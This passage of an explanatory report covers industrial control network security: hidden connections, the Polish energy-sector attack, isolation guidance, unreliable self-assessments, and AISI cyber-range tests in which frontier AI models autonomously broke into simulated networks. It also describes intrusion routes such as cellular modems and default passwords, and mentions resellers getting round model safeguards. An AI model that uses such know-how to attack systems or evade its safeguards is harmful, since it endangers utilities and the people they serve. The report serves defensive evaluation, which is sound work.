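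The asset walk reveals the contractor's server, which staff had assumed was part of the control system. The office firewall has no rule that mentions the plant, but tracing the cables shows that the server connects directly to both networks. Two weeks of recorded traffic then show that the control-room workstation checks passwords with the office login server through the contractor's server.

The recording shows nothing unusual about the chemical-dosing controller, and a search for the utility's public addresses finds only the remote-access device in the offices. Then a technician opens the dosing cabinet and finds a cellular modem. The pump's vendor installed it for remote support and pays its phone bill. The modem plugs directly into the controller, so its traffic never reaches the switch.

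| Connection | On the drawing? | Checks that missed it | Check that found it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's server | No | Firewall rules | Tracing cables | Replace with a one-way link for tank levels |
| Office login server | No | Drawing, asset list | Recorded traffic | Separate accounts inside the plant |
| Modem on the dosing controller | No | Recorded traffic, outside scan, phone bills | Opening the cabinet | Unplug it and give the vendor supervised access |
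| Radio link to the hill tank | As a plain line | Tracing cables | Radio survey | Encrypt it with a dedicated device |

Staff disconnect the contractor's server one morning as a test, before changing the logins. Everything works until the evening, when a relief operator cannot log in. The day operators had used the workstation before, so it had stored a way to check their passwords without the server. A one-hour test would have missed that new users still needed the server to log in.

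After the repairs, the plant is still not strictly air-gapped, because it has a radio link and a one-way link. But an intruder in the office network no longer has a path to the pumps, and the utility knows which connections remain.

### What checks have found

The best-known figures come from Seán McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre. He told a US House of Representatives hearing on 25 May 2011 that his department had carried out hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies and had never found the operations network separated from the company's business network. On average, there were 11 direct connections between the two, and the worst cases had up to 250. After leaving the government, McGurk told FedScoop that he had done more than 500 assessments around the world, and that each time the operator had wrongly assured him there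 was no connection.

These figures are old and come from memory rather than a published survey. They don't show how many of the connections had a good firewall, and companies that receive an assessment may differ from the rest. Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*, by a long-time advocate of monitoring control-system traffic, reports that many control networks now have effective protection at their edge. Even so, McGurk's experience is a strong reason to distrust an operator's unchecked belief that its plant is isolated.

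Anyone can measure the most obvious failures by scanning the internet. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts about 134,000 internet hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024. More than 40,000 are in the United States. Europe's share fell from 36.5% to 32%, which implies a drop of about 4,000 hosts there and a rise of about 9,000 elsewhere. Umbelino's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026) reports little change in the scanning firm Bitsight's own count. Years of official warnings have therefore not reduced the worldwide total.

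One utility may have dozens of hosts, and some hosts may control nothing important, so hosts can't be counted as plants. Counts also depend on what the scanner recognises. On 30 July 2026, Censys (2026) detected 4,148 hosts with Rockwell Automation equipment, 4,117 with one line of Siemens controllers and 2,072 with Schneider Electric equipment. The Schneider figure covers all of the company's products, not only controllers.

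About 70% of the hosts Censys found are on consumer and mobile networks, often because a pump house or well has no other connection. The public record for such an IP address usually lists the phone company rather than the controller's owner, so a researcher may not know whom to warn. An attacker can break in without knowing who the owner is.

Attackers took advantage of this in July 2026. CISA (2026) warned that they were changing the passwords and network addresses of exposed controllers at water utilities, which locked operators out and led to boil-water notices. It urged even utilities with mature security to check their external connections, because operators, vendors and installers had added cellular modems that might not appear in records or routine scans. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure, according to the FBI's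 *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* describes a typical target as a controller wired directly to a cellular modem, often with a weak or factory-set password.

### The attack on Poland's energy sector

The attacks on Poland on 29 December 2025 show how isolation can fail even when no controller is visible on the internet. CERT Polska, the national team that investigates such incidents, published its findings in two parts.

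CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes an attack on at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Each farm's substation had a combined firewall and remote-access device that accepted logins from the internet with only a password. Many of the networks behind these devices were divided into VLANs, but the attacker had administrator rights on the device that controlled the VLANs and so could reach every part. Factory-set passwords then gave the attacker access to much of the equipment. The attacker damaged the controllers that let the grid operator monitor and command the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat plant, the attacker tried to wipe the organisation's computers, but security software blocked the attempt.

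The second report, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, covers a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The investigators traced the attack to a controller with a built-in cellular modem. They first suspected that the controller had been exposed to the internet, but records of Polish internet addresses ruled that out. Its SIM card belonged to a *private APN*, a cellular network that a phone company sets up for one customer's devices and keeps separate from the public internet. The customer was the regional electricity distributor, which used the network to communicate with wind farms and power plants.

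The attack went through these stages:

- The attacker entered a wind farm's network through its internet-facing firewall and logged in to a cellular router there. The router's SIM card gave access to the distributor's private network.
- From 18 December, the attacker scanned that network and found the heat plant's controller. A configuration mistake let any device on the private network contact any other.
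- The controller still had its factory password. The attacker used it as a bridge into the plant's control network and explored that network for a week.
- On the morning of 29 December, the attacker stopped three Siemens controllers and locked them with a password. This shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

The operators first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance that day. They reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

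The attacker failed to log in to the plant's own firewall but did not need to, having entered the network behind it. The wind farm had also followed the distributor's main security rule, which required a simple serial cable for messages between the distributor and the farm's equipment. The rule did not cover the router's administration page, which the installer had connected to the farm's ordinary network, so an audit that checked only the approved data path would have passed the farm.

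CERT Polska found the same configuration mistake at many other Polish organisations and believes it is common abroad. It recommends blocking traffic between devices on a private APN, and treating the network like the internet if the plant cannot verify its settings. The FBI's July notice, published nine days before the Polish findings, had suggested private APNs as one way to isolate cellular modems. Using one is still better than leaving a modem reachable by anyone on the internet, but the Polish case shows that an operator cannot count a private APN as an air gap.

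### Official guidance on connections and emergency isolation

The NCSC published its principles in January 2026 with CISA and agencies from five other countries. The NCSC presents them as goals, not minimum requirements, and accepts that many plants need connections. Before adding a connection, the operator should write down why it is needed, what could go wrong and which senior person accepts the risk.

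The control network should start every connection from the inside, so that none of its devices accepts connections from outside. A vendor who needs access connects to a gateway in a buffer zone between the plant and the outside world, and the gateway passes on only approved traffic. Staff switch the access on when the vendor needs it and off afterwards. The plant can copy its readings through a one-way link to a database in the buffer zone, where office staff can look them up without connecting to the plant.

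CISA launched an emergency planning programme called CI Fortify in May 2026. It asked operators to assume that, in a conflict, outside connections will be unreliable and attackers "will have some access to the OT network", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Operators should plan to keep essential services running in isolation for weeks or months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*.

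The isolation guide from ASD's ACSC, which CISA (2026) published jointly with it on 28 July, turns this into a procedure. The operator identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service, finds out how much its critical customers need, and builds points at which staff can cut the network. Its example is an imaginary electricity company that disconnects in five stages:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control network.
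2. Stop remote access from the company's own offices.
3. Cut all links between the control network and other networks.
4. Cut the less important links to other companies' control networks.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage, so nobody has to argue about it during an attack. It also keeps a paper copy of the plan. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, written for water utilities, highlights the advice to treat every phone company's link as hostile.

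The Polish heat plant would have benefited from such a plan. Its staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30 a.m., while the attacker remained in the network until about 10:10. Disconnecting the cellular controller first would have ended the attacker's access. In Minnesota, the city of Plymouth disconnected its compromised controllers from the cellular network in July 2026, and staff ran two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations by hand. Nearby Braham isolated its affected system, restored a backup and restarted its plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Residents noticed nothing because Braham's water tower usually holds about two days' supply.

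Cutting the connection works less well against an attacker who has already planted malicious code. Stuxnet could do damage without a live connection, and a controller will keep running an altered program after staff unplug the network. The FBI therefore advises operators to compare the programs in their controllers with known good copies, and to check backups before restoring them.

### What isolation costs

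Isolated systems are harder to patch. Updates have to arrive on removable media, which staff must scan first, and the computer they scan it with may itself fall out of date. ASD's ACSC lists both problems as risks of following its own advice. Unpatched flaws build up inside the network and will help any intruder who gets in. This drawback is small for controllers that staff update once a year anyway, but larger for ordinary Windows computers in the control room, which would otherwise receive patches every month.

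Monitoring is also harder if the security team works outside the plant. A one-way link, such as a data diode, can solve much of this by sending out logs and readings without letting commands in. The NCSC suggests keeping such links open even during an emergency. They cost money, though, and ASD's ACSC warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations, for example by blocking replies that two systems expect from each other.

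For a small utility, the biggest drawback of an air gap may be losing remote support, because it might have to wait a day for an engineer who could have fixed the fault from home in ten minutes. Temporary access is a reasonable compromise. If a vendor needs six two-hour sessions a year, the connection needs to be open only 0.14% of the time. An attacker who has broken into the vendor can still use those sessions, so somebody at the plant should watch them.

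The balance depends mostly on geography. A treatment plant in a single building with operators on every shift can do without most of its connections. A company with 30 unstaffed wind farms cannot send someone to a site whenever a setting needs changing. ASD's ACSC accepts that complete isolation may be impossible for such operators and tells them to encrypt their links with dedicated devices, strengthen the boundary of each site and prepare to rebuild systems quickly. These operators therefore depend on firewalls and gateways, which have their own flaws and need prompt patching.

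## What organisations find when they check themselves

An operator usually has to ask its own staff whether its gateways are patched and its plant is still isolated. Outsiders who have checked these answers have often found them too favourable. The error is smaller when staff test actual machines than when they rate themselves on a form.

### Four kinds of check

An organisation carries out a *self-review* to find faults in its systems and fix them. The people who run those systems read the results, and a long list of faults is useful to them. The main temptation for reviewers is to skip anything that would create work or embarrass a colleague.

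*Self-attestation* is a formal statement to a regulator or customer that the organisation meets a rule. Admitting a fault may lose the organisation a contract, so organisations tend to answer "yes" when they are unsure. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) records a discussion among software companies about a rule that requires chief executives to vouch that their firms develop software securely. Some participants valued the rule because it brought security to the attention of top management. Others noted that executives attest only to the best of their knowledge, which leaves room for interpretation, and some felt that many companies do just enough to comply.

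In an *independent audit*, an outsider compares the organisation with a standard and asks for evidence. Auditors have less reason to overlook faults in somebody else's network, but the organisation often chooses and pays them, and they can examine only a sample. Therrien and Hastings (2026), in *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments*, surveyed certified assessors of US defence contractors and found no uniform method for choosing that sample. Two assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same company. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the Pentagon had no process for verifying that firms authorised to do these audits met all the requirements.

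In an *attack test*, or penetration test, an organisation pays outsiders to try to break in. The testers have no reason to accept a policy document as proof that its systems are secure. But their time is limited, and the client decides which systems are off limits. At a water plant, these usually include the live controllers. The testers may therefore miss some ways in, whether or not they manage to break in.

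Organisations easily mistake attestation for review. Somebody at a utility can fill in a security questionnaire in an afternoon without touching a single machine.

### A useful routine

A small utility could base its self-review on six checks. Two of the minimum intervals below, monthly for the asset list and yearly for the backup test, come from the 2023 edition of CISA's performance goals for infrastructure operators. The other intervals are reasonable but not official.

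| Check | How often | Weak answer | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset list | Monthly | "We keep an inventory" | Ten devices picked in the plant are on the list, and ten picked from the list are in the plant |
| Exposed services | Daily by software, monthly by a person | "The firewall blocks everything" | A scan of every public address, with a named owner for each open service |
| Missing patches | Weekly | "Updates are automatic" | The version number read from the machine itself |
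| Default passwords | At installation, then every quarter | "Our policy forbids them" | The factory password fails when somebody tries it |
| Old accounts | Monthly, and whenever somebody leaves | "Personnel tells us about leavers" | Every account matches a current employee or vendor |
| Backups | Sample files every quarter, a full rebuild every year | "The backup ran last night" | A spare machine runs from the restored copy |

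Some of these tests carry risks. Entering wrong passwords repeatedly can lock a controller, so staff should try factory passwords on a spare or during a maintenance shutdown. The monthly check of exposed services does not replace the full isolation audit.

Organisations need to test their backups by restoring them, because a backup can run without errors and still save the wrong version of a file. Suppose the town water utility restores its saved program for the chemical-dosing controller onto a spare. The program loads, but its dosing limits are two years out of date because the engineer who changed them never saved the new version. The backup software had copied the old file every night and reported success.

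### From "we have a policy" to "we tested ten machines"

The Pentagon's assessment centre for contractors, DIBCAC (2020), has different levels of confidence in different kinds of proof. It calls a contractor's self-assessment "basic". Reading the contractor's documents and discussing them with staff gives medium confidence. High confidence requires assessors to watch staff demonstrate that a control works. An organisation can apply the same scale to itself by asking an employee from another team to watch the demonstration.

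Testing ten machines is much better than reading the policy, but it reliably catches only common failures. Suppose the utility has 300 office computers and checks a random sample for a particular patch. The table gives the chance of finding at least one unpatched computer.

| Computers without the patch | Chance if staff test 10 | Chance if staff test 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 of 300 | 95% | Over 99% |
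| 30 of 300 | 66% | 96% |
| 3 of 300 | 10% | 27% |

Ten clean results are good evidence that the update system broadly works. They are weak evidence about whether three forgotten computers are still exposed, and an intruder may need only one. A utility can sample its ordinary office machines but should check every device that can be reached from the internet. The sample must also be random, because staff who choose the machines themselves will tend to pick the ones they know best.

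New Zealand's NCSC, in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), suggests 11 questions that senior leaders might put to their security teams. A plain yes is enough to answer some questions, such as whether the organisation has a policy for receiving reports of flaws. Others require a result, such as what came out of the last tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary attack, or how the organisation would manage if it had to patch more often. The best way to answer that last question is to install a month's patches in a week and record what is left over.

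CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) are meant to be measurable, which makes them a better basis for a review than general aims. They are voluntary and cover both IT and OT, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*. The new edition adds a category called "Govern", which Cybersecurity Dive describes as an attempt to involve business leaders in overseeing security. Involving them is sensible because the person who finds an unsupported firewall rarely controls the budget to replace it.

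### British departments before and after GovAssure

Until 2023, British government departments rated their own security each year and nobody validated the ratings. Even by these generous ratings, officials estimated that only 25% of government organisations met the minimum standards in 2022. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) calls the data limited and subjective.

A scheme called GovAssure replaced the old ratings in April 2023. A department chooses some of its critical systems and rates each one against a framework written by the UK's NCSC. An independent assessor then reviews the ratings and the evidence for them. In the first year, 35 organisations rated 72 systems, and assessors reviewed 58 of them. The National Audit Office reports that departments, particularly those with the weakest security, had "largely overestimated" their resilience.

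The auditors did not publish the size of the overestimate, but they named asset management, monitoring and incident planning among the weakest areas. A department that does not know which systems it has will also overrate itself on everything else, because it leaves the systems it has forgotten out of its assessment.

Departments' security was probably worse than the reviewed systems suggested. GovAssure assessed only a small proportion of critical systems and excluded legacy systems, of which departments reported at least 228. According to Computer Weekly, Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, later told MPs that officials "were probably unrealistic in relying upon self-assessment".

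### Australian agencies and the evidence for their claims

Australian federal agencies also rate themselves, and the Australian National Audit Office has asked some of them for proof. In one audit of 18 agencies, five had claimed a level called "managing", but only one had suitable evidence, according to iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year*. HR Career's *Cyber immaturity revealed* reported that in a later audit of 19 agencies, only two claimed that level and both could support it.

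Agencies may have become more careful once they knew that auditors would ask, but the numbers are too small to be sure. They also cover only claims to have reached one demanding level, so they do not show whether agencies that rated themselves lower were right.

Self-assessment results depend heavily on what organisations are asked, as recent Australian figures show. GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* reports that 79% of entities declared effective compliance on technology security. However, ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) reports that only 22% were at Maturity Level 2, the level most federal agencies must reach, of the Essential Eight, a set of eight defences that includes patching and backups. The two reports may not cover exactly the same bodies, but the gap is too wide for that to be the whole explanation.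 It is also easier to declare compliance in general than to claim eight specific defences.

Even the 22% figure includes credit for compensating controls. ANAO found that these controls at the department that runs Parliament House did not cover all systems, and that for seven of the eight strategies they fell short of what the risk required (IDM, *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight*). IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* reports that the government now plans to pilot outside verification of agencies' ratings to counter what an official report calls "optimism bias".

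### US defence contractors

Since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors that handle certain sensitive information to meet 110 security requirements. Contractors score themselves from −203 to 110, losing one, three or five points for most unmet requirements. A 2019 inspector general's report found that contractors did not apply the requirements consistently. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that the Pentagon responded by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which many contractors would need an outside audit every three years.

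Merrill Research surveyed 302 contractors in May 2026 for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. According to MeriTalk (2026), the average self-reported score rose from −12 in 2024 to 33 in 2025 and 51 in 2026. Over the same period, the share of contractors very or extremely confident in their score fell from 94% to 89% and then to 65%. A score of 51 still means a contractor has failed at least a dozen requirements.

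Confidence may have fallen because contractors were preparing for audits and examining their systems more closely. That would be a good sign, because their doubts would be based on testing and not just on a completed form. The survey cannot show whether this is the reason.

Among the surveyed contractors that had already had an outside audit, only 63% passed at the first attempt, even though nearly all of these contractors had paid for help preparing. They were audited before most contractors needed a certificate, and were probably better prepared than the rest. This is the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison for the industry, because no public data set pairs each contractor's own score with the auditor's.

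The contractor MORSECORP reported a self-assessed score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Justice Department, a consultant the company had hired told it in July 2022 that its true score was −142. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* notes that the company had put only 22% of the required controls in place. MORSECORP later paid $4.6 million to settle a fraud case. Such cases reach the courts because they are extreme, so they show how wrong a self-rating can be without establishing the typical error.

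The Pentagon suspended the planned outside audits on 13 July 2026 but kept the self-assessments, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). The main complaint was cost. One official estimate put compliance at about $594,000 per certification for a small business that needed an outside audit, and $389,000 for one that could assess itself. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that government assessors will still evaluate some contractors during the pause. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the programme to rely less on assessments made at a single point in time. Her argument is good, because a three-year certificate is little evidence that a contractor has installed patches released last week.

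### American water utilities

A 2018 US law requires water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so. They do not have to submit the assessment itself, so the EPA can judge its quality only through inspections.

In May 2024 the EPA announced that more than 70% of the utilities it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic requirements of this law. Some assessments lacked sections the law requires. Inspectors also found utilities that had never changed factory passwords, let all staff share one login or left former employees with access. The six checks above would have found all of these faults.

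The 70% figure is hard to interpret because the EPA's alert did not give the number of inspections, and inspectors may have chosen utilities they already had doubts about. A missing section in a document is also different from a weakness that gives an attacker access to the plant. But the utilities could all have known what the law required, and the faults were easy to find.

In 2023, the EPA tried to have states check cyber security during routine inspections of water systems. Several states and two water industry associations challenged the plan in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. Most utilities' security therefore still depends on the problems they find themselves.

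### AISI searches its own cloud

AI could make self-review more thorough. AISI, the British institute that tested OpenAI's models on simulated networks, also used several frontier models to check its own systems for misconfigurations. A *misconfiguration* is a wrong setting, such as a permission that lets one user read another's files. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which used a full copy of the institute's research platform with no real data and no users.

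The engineers assumed that an attacker already had the access of an ordinary researcher and wanted other researchers' data or passwords. They used three methods:

- **Reading the code.** A commercial coding agent reviewed the platform's source code for weaknesses.
- **Automatic probing.** An agent with a researcher's access tried by itself to reach information that a researcher should not see.
- **Supervised attack.** A security researcher directed the model, approved each action before it ran and followed up the best leads by hand.

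Reading the code took the least effort to start and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but it also produced the most false alarms. An experienced engineer who knew the platform found that many of the reported problems were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate compromises, and others were already guarded against elsewhere in the code. Sorting the reports needed AISI's most experienced people, so this method ended up taking the most human time. AISI did not publish a count of the false alarms.

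Both of the other methods uncovered a serious fault in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in usage fees, and fees for the whole project were less than £1,000, not counting staff time.

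The exercise also tested AISI's alerting systems. A basic commercial system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take over credentials. An organisation that only checks whether its monitoring is switched on would not have found these gaps.

A small utility could not easily repeat the exercise. AISI had the source code, a separate copy of its platform and engineers who could tell a real fault from a harmless one. A utility buys most of its software, and testing live controllers with an AI agent could stop a pump. This kind of search should be grouped with the AI-based defensive tools, even though the fees are low. A utility can reasonably ask its cloud and software suppliers whether they run such searches, and the New Zealand agency suggests a similar question about suppliers' use of AI.

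The low price also matters for attackers. A criminal who has stolen one employee's password starts in roughly the same position as AISI's agents, though the agents also had permission to try things openly for two weeks.

### Is self-review worth anything without enforcement?

The British and American findings justify distrust of the ratings organisations give themselves. They are weaker evidence against self-review, because most of the organisations were scoring themselves for an authority rather than looking for faults to fix. The result of a check such as trying to log in with a factory password also doesn't depend on who runs it.

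Self-review is most reliable for faults of this kind, which can be seen directly on a machine: a missing patch, an open service, an account whose owner left last year. It is poor at finding devices that nobody has listed and faults that are dangerous only in combination, like those in AISI's five-step route. It also tends to miss faults in whatever the reviewer built, since people rarely question their own assumptions. Confidence is no guide to accuracy either. When Kiteworks, another compliance vendor, tested contractors' understanding of the Pentagon's suspension, those who felt "very confident" scored the same as those who felt "somewhat confident", MeriTalk reported.

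Enforcement can also make organisations less willing to check themselves. MORSECORP's consultant gave it an honest assessment, which then became evidence against it. The US fraud statute also covers deliberate ignorance, but a manager may still prefer not to commission a report that could be used in court. Regulators could reduce the problem by asking for evidence that a utility tests its systems and fixes the faults it finds, and by punishing false statements more heavily than admitted weaknesses.

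Outside reviews also do not fix the weaknesses they find. GovAssure ended its first year in July 2024 with agreed improvement plans, but by November the officials in charge had not asked departments for progress updates. One in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. New South Wales had the power to audit its agencies' self-ratings and was supposed to start in 2020–21, but iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value* found that it had not audited any.

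Some outside checks cost an operator almost nothing. CISA scans the internet addresses of US organisations that sign up and regularly reports the flaws it finds, free of charge. The UK NCSC's free Early Warning service alerts organisations to signs of attack or weakness on their networks. Australia's cyber agency notified government entities 223 times in 2025 of possible malicious activity that its own monitoring had detected, according to Insurance Business' *Australia’s cyber posture shows progress*. Two neighbouring utilities could also lend each other an engineer for a day, so that someone who did not build the system checks it.

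Remote scans can cover more systems than inspectors can visit. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general had 1,062 drinking water systems scanned from outside, without breaking into any. The scan found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them (9%), which together served about 27 million people. The other 91% may also have had poor security, since an outside scan can miss cellular modems and cannot test a backup or find a former employee's account inside the plant.

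Warnings alone often lead organisations to fix vulnerable devices, but far from always. In 2023 CISA sent organisations 1,754 free notices about specific internet-facing devices with flaws used in ransomware attacks. In 852 cases (49%), the owner patched the device, protected it in another way or took it offline. CISA could not confirm a fix in the other 902.

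## Tests and incidents: do the measures stop AI-assisted attackers?

No published study has tested the same AI attacker against the same network before and after an organisation patched it, isolated it and reviewed its defences, so the available evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured how well similar measures work against ordinary attackers, laboratories have tested AI models on simulated networks, and investigators have recovered attackers' files from a few real intrusions.

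### Results against ordinary attackers

Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme the British government launched in 2014, overlaps with the three measures. It requires firewalls, secure settings, restricted user accounts, protection against malicious software and prompt updates, with serious flaws fixed within 14 days. It does not require network isolation. For the basic certificate, organisations assess themselves by questionnaire and an outside assessor reads the answers.

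*Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (Such and colleagues, 2019) assessed whether the scheme's five controls would protect small and medium-sized firms against 200 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with ready-made tools. The controls fully or partly blocked nearly all the attacks. This good result is unsurprising, since publicly known flaws usually have a patch. The study also excluded attackers who write their own exploits, which AI is making easier to do.

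The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. This figure reflects real losses, but careful firms are more likely to apply for a certificate, and they may also train their staff better or replace old equipment sooner.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and each year 1% of careful firms and 6% of careless ones make a claim. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of other firms are, then 1.5% of certified firms and 4.5% of the others make a claim. Certified firms are then a third as likely to make a claim, only because more of them are careful.

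For this effect to explain the whole 92%, careless firms would have to make claims at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. That ratio seems high, so the controls probably account for some of the 92%, but the figure does not show how much.

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour reviewed the wider research on which security controls reduce losses most. Attack surface management (finding and removing services that outsiders can reach) consistently came first, and fast patching came second. How well an organisation ran a control mattered more than whether it had one. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login protected individual accounts well, but worked less well across whole organisations because they applied it inconsistently.

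This supports ranking patching and exposure first, and it gives a reason for self-review, since a questionnaire records only whether a control exists. However, most of the studies compare firms that chose their own controls, so they have the same problem as the insurance figure. They also describe attackers who worked at human speed.

### AISI's early ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which researchers test attacks and defences. AISI's early ranges contained a weak route for the AI model to find, so they resembled organisations that had neglected basic security.

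*The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving when the budget ran out.

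*Cooling Tower* simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which makes it more relevant to utilities. Mythos Preview did not complete it in April, but that is weak evidence that control systems are safe, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network and had no proper chance to attack the industrial part. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later tests the model completed *Cooling Tower* in three of ten attempts and *The Last Ones* in six of ten. With only ten attempts in each round, chance could explain the rise from three to six on *The Last Ones*. The *Cooling Tower* completions are harder to dismiss, because no model had solved that range before.

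Neither range had defenders who could respond to the attack, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The results therefore show what may happen to an organisation that has not taken basic security measures, but not whether those measures would stop the attack. AISI promised harder ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response.

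### Zero Energy, a hardened network

The first published result from a hardened range, Zero Energy, came on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and deliberately left no way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC reviewed its design.

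*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network's defences, which were better organised than those of most utilities. The offices, network management and research each had a separate login system. Administrators used a dedicated workstation, and the machines signed or encrypted their internal traffic and ran automatic protection software.

Each model started on a machine that could connect to the research network but had no password for it. The model's goal was to recover the scrambled password of the network's main administrator, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. The model received no further instructions.

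| Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| *The Last Ones*, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| *The Last Ones*, later | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| *The Last Ones*, later | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| *Cooling Tower*, April | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| *Cooling Tower*, later | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
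| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median successful run cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models went beyond known techniques. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found that GPT-6 Astra performed much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests on real software without planted flaws, though neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

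Zero Energy is less clear evidence than it first appears that patching, network isolation and self-review fail against AI-assisted attackers.

**Patching.** AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November on machines that had no patches from September 2026 or later. The Windows systems were therefore at least ten weeks behind and presumably lacked Microsoft's October update, which had a record number of fixes. CISA's new rules give federal agencies far less time to fix the most urgent flaws. Zero Energy was still in better condition than many real networks. Current patches might have made little difference if the models relied mainly on techniques they had devised themselves.

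**Isolation.** AISI meant the models to break into an outward-facing machine first and work inwards from there. But a misconfigured router let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach the protected internal services directly. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI accepts that the models in effect started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The test therefore does not show whether the outer boundary would have held.

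**Self-review.** Experts had modelled the likely threats and reviewed the design before the test, but the wrong setting remained. A design review checks what a network should do, so finding this fault required someone to try to reach an internal service from outside, as in an isolation audit. If AISI and its specialist partners can overlook such a fault in a small network they built themselves, a utility can overlook one in a network that has grown over 20 years.

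Several other conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off, and nobody was watching for intruders. AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because they did not work well in the simulation. The lack of human guidance and internet access worked against the models. The simulation's smaller size could have helped or hindered them, because a real company has more machines, cloud services and employees, which make it harder to explore but also offer more ways in. Thesis9 notes that AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

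GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time against the network with the outdated patches and the faulty router, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Hardening therefore gave some protection against OpenAI's best model of the summer but very little against its successors a few months later.

Attackers do not always have the newest model. In his article on the rise in attacks since September, Martin reports that they combine freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Those using open models may still be closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's level, so hardening probably stops more of today's attackers than the two Astra results suggest. Resellers could narrow that gap quickly if they can get round the safeguards that AISI had switched off.

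NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

### Networks that fight back

Zero Energy fulfilled only half of AISI's promise because it had protection software but no people or AI systems to respond to an attack. *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, a set of open test networks from Fudan University, adds some defences.

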